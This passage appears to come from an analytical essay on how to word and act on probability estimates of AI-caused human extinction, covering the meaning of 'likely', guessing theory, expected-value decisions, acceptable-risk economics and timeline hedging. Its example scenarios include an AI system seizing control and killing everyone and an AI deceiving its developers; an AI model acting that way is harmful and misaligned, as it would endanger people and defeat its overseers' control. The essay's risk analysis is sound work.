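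- **The kind of answer.** Someone who has to state a percentage is less likely to be swayed by the strongest rival than someone who only forms an impression.

The strongest-rival effect could be larger for extinction than it was in the raffles, because nobody knows the true probability. Windschitl and Wells suspected that the effect would be stronger in ordinary life, where people often don't know the true odds and so can't use them to correct their impressions.

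Researchers could test this directly by giving several groups the same forecast in different forms: a total alone, a list of paths without numbers, a list with numbers, or a list with both numbers and a total. They could ask some people in each group for a percentage and others for a verbal rating. If the groups that saw a list with numbers gave the lowest answers, the unlikelihood effect would be the bigger danger for anyone publishing an estimate. If the groups that saw a list without numbers gave much higher answers than the rest, forecasters would have reason to be more careful with vivid lists of disasters.

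### What "likely" means

Saying only that an outcome is "likely" does not avoid these problems, because people disagree about what the word means. On one view, an outcome is likely if its probability is above one half, while on another it only has to be more probable than each of the alternatives. If a survival scenario had a probability of 30% and seven alternatives had 10% each, survival would be unlikely in the first sense and likely in the second.

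The philosopher Seth Yalcin and the linguist Daniel Lassiter have proposed treating "likely" like "tall". A tall child may be shorter than a short basketball player, because the height that counts as tall depends on the comparison. An outcome is likely if its probability is above a threshold that depends on the context. Klecha, in *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, accepts that context sets the threshold but disagrees with Lassiter about the kind of scale "likely" has. He points out that a cup can be "totally full" while nobody says that a defeat is "totally likely".

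An experiment in *Talking about probability* (2015) supports this. In it, 425 people answered questions about a game show with two to five candidates, in which the host picks the winner by drawing one of 100 balls marked with the candidates' names. If candidate A has 40 balls, a single rival has 60, but four rivals have 15 each. People were more willing to accept "The winner is probably candidate A" when there were more rivals, although A's chance was still 40%.

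A fixed threshold of one half can't explain that result. A rule that counts any candidate with more than an equal share as the probable winner predicted the answers less well than a rule based on how useful the word would be for conveying a degree of belief. The experiment can't show whether people respond to the number of rivals or to the strength of the strongest one, because each rival has fewer balls when there are more of them.

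In either case, a forecaster who reserves "likely" and "probably" for chances above one half can't assume that her listeners do the same.

### Why the best guess depends on the question

People may accept "likely" for a chance below one half because they hear it as a guess. As with Latif's choice of law school, the best guess can be improbable and can change with the question. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain this as a trade-off between being right and being specific. They give each guess a value:

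value of a guess = P(guess) × J^(share of the possible answers that it rules out)

J measures how much the guesser cares about being specific. If J is 1, only the probability counts, and the best guess is one that can't be wrong, such as "one of the eight scenarios will happen." The more she cares about being specific, the more willing she is to accept a lower probability for a narrower answer.

The next table applies the formula to the list with one survival scenario, using J = 16. If the question is which of the eight scenarios will happen, the survival scenario rules out the other seven, while "humanity dies out" rules out only one. If the question is whether humanity will survive, each of the two answers rules out the other.

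| Question | "Humanity survives" | "Humanity dies out" |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the eight scenarios will happen? | 0.3 × 16^(7/8) = 3.4 | 0.7 × 16^(1/8) = 1.0 |
| Will humanity survive? | 0.3 × 16^(1/2) = 1.2 | 0.7 × 16^(1/2) = 2.8 |

The ranking of the two guesses reverses even though the forecaster's credences are the same. "Humanity dies out" is never the best guess about the eight scenarios, whatever the value of J, because replacing one of the extinction scenarios with the survival scenario gives an equally specific guess with a probability of 90% instead of 70%. Someone who thinks about the future one scenario at a time may therefore never arrive at extinction as her answer, even if she gives it a probability of 70%.

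Dorst and Mandelkern use the same formula to explain the answers about Linda. She may or may not be a bank teller, and may or may not be a feminist, which gives four combinations. "Feminist bank teller" rules out three of them, and "bank teller" rules out two. If J is 16, the longer description is the better guess whenever Linda is more likely than not to be a feminist if she is a bank teller. Suppose she has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Then "bank teller" has a value of 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, and "feminist bank teller" has a value of 0.04 × 8 = 0.32.

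This makes the usual answer easier to understand but not correct, since the question was which description was more probable. A forecaster who prefers the detailed story about the escaped AI system may be making the same substitution. Even if the story is a good guess about how extinction would happen, it may be a poor guide to how likely extinction is.

There is some direct evidence that people guess this way. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a study in which people guessed the color of a ball drawn at random from a box of 12. They could name as many of the four colors as they liked. When nine balls were the same color, most people named only that color. When there were three balls of each color, nearly everyone named all four. When the colors were split six, three, two and one, about half named one color and half named two.

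Dorst and Mandelkern's theory predicted most of these answers well, but it failed for a box with five, three, three and one. It predicted that most people would name two colors, but they mostly named one or three, presumably because it seems arbitrary to include only one of two equally common colors. A rival theory by Quillien and his colleagues predicts this. On both theories, people may name an outcome that they think will probably not happen, so a listener can't work out a probability from a guess.

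### Wording an estimate

A clear statement gives the listener both answers and says which is which:

1. **Name the division.** Say how you divided up the future, for example "into eight scenarios" or "by the method that kills people". Otherwise, nobody can interpret a claim about the most likely one.
2. **Give the total for the outcome before describing any single world.** Use a number, and include the deadline and any condition, so that readers don't have to reconstruct them.
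3. **Then give the most likely world with its own probability.** Say which outcome it belongs to, especially if that isn't the most probable outcome.
4. **If you list more worlds, show that they add up to the total.** Use a short table or a pie chart. The flea scenario stated the total before the list and some people still lost track of it, so one mention at the beginning may not be enough.
5. **Put a number next to words such as "likely" and "probably".** A rough number or a range will do.

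Consider the sentence "AI will most likely wipe us out." Two forecasters could both say it and disagree about whether humanity will probably survive. One has the list with seven extinction scenarios and means the most probable outcome. She could say:

"I divided the possible futures up to 2100 into eight scenarios. AI causes human extinction in seven of them, which together have a probability of 70%. The most likely single scenario, at 30%, is that developers keep control and humanity survives."

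The other has the swapped list and means the most likely world. He could say:

"I divided the possible futures up to 2100 into eight scenarios. Humanity survives in seven of them, which have a total probability of 70%. The most likely single scenario, at 30%, is that one AI system seizes control and kills everyone."

Now take the sentence "The most likely way for AI to kill everyone is an engineered pandemic." A hurried listener may hear that such a pandemic is likely, or that it would probably be the cause if AI did kill everyone. Suppose the speaker believes neither. She could say:

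"I think there is a 12% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 88% chance that it doesn't. The 12% is the sum of 5% for an engineered pandemic, which is the most likely method, and 7% for all other methods combined."

On these numbers, the pandemic is the most likely method, but it accounts for only 5/12, or about 42%, of the extinction risk, so if AI does kill everyone, it will probably do so in some other way.

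Careful wording won't remove every false impression, since people reacted to the layout of the hurricane map even with the percentages in front of them, but it gives listeners a number to check their impressions against. If there is room for only one number, as in a headline about whether humanity will survive, it should be the total probability of the outcome. Reporting only the most likely world can cause the kind of confusion that followed the title of *AI 2027*.

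## Choosing which claim to act on

The total probability of extinction answers a headline's question about whether humanity will survive, but someone who has to make a decision needs to know more. She also needs to know how good or bad each outcome would be and how much her choice would change. Economists combine these into an expected value, the average of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

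expected value of an action = Σ P(w) × (value of the action's result in w), over all worlds w

### When the best plan for the most likely world is wrong

Suppose a government can either let a company release a powerful AI system now or make the company test it for two years first. On the scale in the table, never having the system counts as 0.

| World | Probability | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
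| The system is safe | 85% | +100 | +80 |
| It has a fatal flaw that testing would find | 5% | −1,000 | 0 |
| It has a fatal flaw that testing would miss | 10% | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| **Expected value** | | **−65** | **−32** |

Testing the system has a better expected value than releasing it now, because testing avoids a loss of 1,000 points in the 5% case. This is true even though releasing now is the better choice in the most likely world, where it gains 20 points, and a safe system is also the most probable outcome.

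How much a possible world matters to a decision depends on the options available. The flaw that testing would miss doesn't affect this choice, because the loss is 1,000 points either way. It would settle the choice if the government could also ban the system permanently, because a ban is worth 0 and beats both of the other options.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses expected value to argue for research on AI safety. He had joined the advisory panel of an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, Critch's co-author, set up to bring mathematicians into the field. Gowers writes that if these mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

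The figure is right if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%, because a thousandth of the world's population is a little over eight million people. If mathematicians instead cut a 10% risk by a thousandth, to 9.99%, the expected number of lives saved would be about 820,000.

The calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, since a fall from 50% to 49.9% would save just as many lives in expectation. This helps Gowers, who is too uncertain about the risk to defend any particular figure. But the calculation does depend on whether the research could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which he presents only as a hypothetical. The eight million is also an average over a one-in-a-thousand chance that the work saves everyone and a 999-in-a-thousand chance that it saves nobody.

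A large expected value doesn't make the research the best option either. According to Gowers, Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

### How much risk to accept

Expected value can also set a limit on acceptable risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* imagines a planner who wants the best for humanity and has to decide whether to build transformative AI. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, AI takes over and either kills everyone immediately or makes consumption grow much faster, by 30% a year in the paper's main example. If W₀ is the value of the future without the AI, W₁ is its value if the takeover goes well, and extinction has a value of zero, then:

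highest acceptable risk = 1 − W₀ / W₁

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which the paper measures with a coefficient of risk aversion. These are its results when the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even enormous growth can't compensate for much risk of losing everything. The paper describes 1.5 as realistic.

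The 0.28% limit also depends heavily on how close people's well-being already is to its ceiling. The paper's results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level people need to survive, which puts well-being within 0.5% of the ceiling. If present consumption were 20 times that level, the same formula would give a limit of about 14%.

The paper also estimates how much consumption the planner would give up to make the AI safe. With a coefficient of 1, she would give up 87.5% of it every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, even though she would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were no transformative AI. These results are consistent because, at 30% growth, giving up seven eighths of consumption sets people back by only about seven years.

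Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can still disagree about whether to accept it. The paper notes that a few political leaders or company heads may make the actual decision, and that they could be unusually willing to take risks.

### What a single probability leaves out

The paper also gives illustrative scenarios in which very different beliefs lead to similar probabilities of doom. The table shows the rest of the future worked out for three of them.

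| | Even odds at every stage | People probably keep control | AI takes over but is probably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformative AI, no takeover | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| Takeover that brings abundance | 6% | 11% | 65% |
| Doom | 19% | 20% | 15% |

Preventing a takeover would remove the risk of doom in all three cases, but it would also give up a 65% chance of abundance in the third case, compared with 6% in the first.

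Two forecasters who agree about everything except the source of the risk may need different plans. A reader of Bates's essay on low-risk worlds illustrated this with urns. Someone receives one of two urns at random and draws a ball from it, and her total chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10%. The reader described three of the many pairs of urns that would give that total. The table shows how many percentage points each of two interventions would take off the 10%. One halves the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from whichever urn she has, and the other halves her chance of receiving the riskier urn.

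| Risk in each urn | Safer draw | Better chance of the safer urn |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 4.7 | 0.05 |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) or 99.1% (one time in ten) | 0.1 | 5.0 |

Which urn she gets hardly matters with the first pair, but with the last pair it almost determines the result, so making the draw safer achieves very little.

Suppose three quarters of experts are nearly certain that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, and the rest are nearly certain that it isn't. If the difficulty is a fact of nature, nobody can change which urn humanity has. But the difficulty may depend on who builds the AI. Large companies might find the safety work easy, while small groups without safety staff might find it almost impossible. In that case, limiting who can build it would give humanity a better chance of the safer urn. We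 can't tell from Bates's survey which explanation is right, so even a high chance of a low-risk world would not prove that safety work has little value.

Bates was right, though, that people should try to find out which world they are in. In his example of the house, the risk of fire is 50% a year if Smith did the wiring and 1% otherwise, or 10% on average. Suppose a fire would cost the owner $200,000, while rewiring would cost $30,000 and reduce the risk to 1%. Over the next year, her expected cost is about $20,000 if she does nothing and $32,000 if she rewires. If an inspector can tell her who did the wiring, she can rewire only if it was Smith, and her expected cost falls to about $7,500. The inspection is therefore worth up to about $12,500 to her. She could not have worked out that figure from the 10% average alone.

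### Planning for worlds where effort matters

If effort would make little difference in some worlds, it makes sense to concentrate on the others. Suppose a safety project would have these effects under three risk hypotheses:

| Alignment is | Credence | Risk without the project | Risk with it | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25 points |
| Moderately hard | 20% | 50% | 30% | 4 points |
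| Very hard | 30% | 99% | 98% | 0.3 points |

The researchers should design their project mainly for the moderately hard case because it provides 88% of the benefit, even though they think it is the least likely.

Other people can easily mistake such a plan for a forecast. Readers raised this objection to summaries of an interview with Paul Christiano. Some of them agreed that people should plan as if the world is robust, because a fragile world will probably end soon whatever they do, but that is no evidence that the world is robust. One reader compared the situation to falling from a 90-story building. Almost all the value of the falling person's actions lies in the unlikely case that there is a net below, so she should plan for a net without expecting one.

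The mistake matters most when someone uses the plan's assumption to make a different decision. A person still on the roof, deciding whether to jump, should use the actual chance that there is a net. The researchers may assume that alignment is moderately hard in designing their project, but a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence should consider all three hypotheses. Relying on several convenient assumptions also quickly lowers a plan's chance of working. If a plan needs three independent assumptions to be true, and each has a 20% chance, it has less than a 1% chance of working.

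Planning for a middling outcome doesn't avoid the problem. A writer on LessWrong, drawing lessons from COVID-19 for the arrival of advanced AI, argued that the median outcome is usually what happens, so anyone who wants to predict a crisis should mostly ignore the best and worst cases. A critic asked what to do if humanity dies in the median outcome too, and offered two possible sets of probabilities:

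| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| People fully solve alignment, and utopia follows | 1% | 1% |
| Nobody ever builds AGI | 1% | 1% |
| Partly aligned AI, good world | 48% | – |
| Partly aligned AI, bad world | 49% | 1% |
| Extinction or worse | 1% | 97% |

With the first set, ignoring the extremes barely harms a prediction. But the median falls exactly between the good world and the bad one, so a planner who prepares for only one of them neglects about half the probability. With the second set, which the critic thought was closer to the truth, the median outcome is extinction, and preparing for it achieves nothing. The critic proposed aiming at least for the median among the outcomes in which humanity survives. This is better advice for a planner, because a plan is useful only where it can make a difference.

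### Hedging across dates

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to when AI will arrive. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, but Ord's point doesn't depend on the exact figures. He argues that it would be a mistake to act as if AI will arrive in the next term just because that is the most likely one. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if AI arrives in that term and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 3.5 points, so a flexible plan worth 5 points at any date is better.

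Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for AI arriving early, when they would be least ready. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. He also advises against tying every plan to today's circumstances, because different companies, technologies and political leaders may dominate by 2035.

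His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with about a one in five chance that it would arrive within five years. On that view, a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. It is a better choice than a project that takes effect immediately if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good, assuming AI doesn't arrive first. For someone who puts the chance of AI within five years at 50%, the book would have to do more than twice as much good.

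One commenter agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early dates. The commenter put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years at 50%, and considered early arrival more dangerous. The commenter also thought that work aimed at early dates was easier to plan, because less would have changed, and that it would usually stay useful if AI came later, while work aimed at late dates was less likely to help if AI came early.

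A larger effect can outweigh a lower probability. Suppose AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, and effort does three times as much good if it arrives then as it does if AI arrives later. The earlier arrival then provides 54% of the expected benefit. This doesn't justify putting all the effort into preparing for it, since each additional project aimed at the same period will probably achieve less than the last.

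Another commenter disagreed that people working on AI risk already hedge well against the possibility that powerful AI arrives early. The commenter thought too many of them work on alignment research, which is less likely to succeed in time if AI comes soon, and too few work on delaying powerful AI.

A third objection was that Ord's milestone is vague. He illustrates it with AI that could take over, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the pace of technological progress. These could arrive at quite different times. Ord replied that he wanted to estimate the deadline for work on AI to have its effect, and that no precisely defined event would serve as well. His reply is reasonable, but different projects have different deadlines. People need to solve alignment before AI could take over, whereas a program to support unemployed workers could still help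 after that point if humans remained in control.

### Combining scenarios with numbers

Harford doubts that exchanging estimates of p(doom) is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. He points out that people also make forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. He accepts that forecasts can improve decisions where data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather. But he retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book *Scenarios* about mainframe planners who overlooked laptops, and he thinks they would have done better to hire a science-fiction writer.

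The company might have realized from a story about laptops that its product could become obsolete, but its planners would still have needed some idea of how likely that was to decide how much to spend on changing direction. Similarly, *AI 2027* could prompt a government to ask how it would detect an AI system that was deceiving its developers, but the story alone can't show how much to spend on detection.

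Central banks already use both scenarios and forecast distributions. US Federal Reserve staff put both in their December 2018 briefing for the committee that sets interest rates. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios as narratives without probabilities, and forecast distributions as probabilities with little economic explanation. They propose giving each scenario a weight consistent with the overall distribution.

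A simplified version of this method can check a forecast of extinction. Suppose a forecaster puts the total risk at 12%. She thinks the risk would be 30% if companies race to build superintelligence and 3% if governments slow them down, and she considers no other possibilities. Her total implies that a race has a probability of one third:

1/3 × 30% + 2/3 × 3% = 12%

If she actually thinks a race is more likely than not, her figures are inconsistent, because the total risk would then be above 16.5%.

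The 30% and the 3% are conditional forecasts, the kind people often need when making decisions. Alexander gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. He puts conditional questions first on his list of remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

Conditional forecasts can mislead a decision-maker who reads them as predictions of what her choice would cause. For example, governments might slow AI development only after a frightening accident. Extinction risk could then be higher in worlds with a slowdown than in worlds without one, even if the slowdown itself reduced the risk.

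### When to use each

- Use scenarios to discover what could go wrong and to prepare specific responses. Include some unlikely ones if they would do great harm or if preparation would make a large difference.
- Use the total probability of an outcome to decide whether a risk exceeds a limit you have already set. The limit should reflect how bad the outcome would be and what you would gain by taking the risk.
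- Use both to choose between plans. Estimate how each plan would turn out in each scenario, weight the results by probability, and compare the totals.
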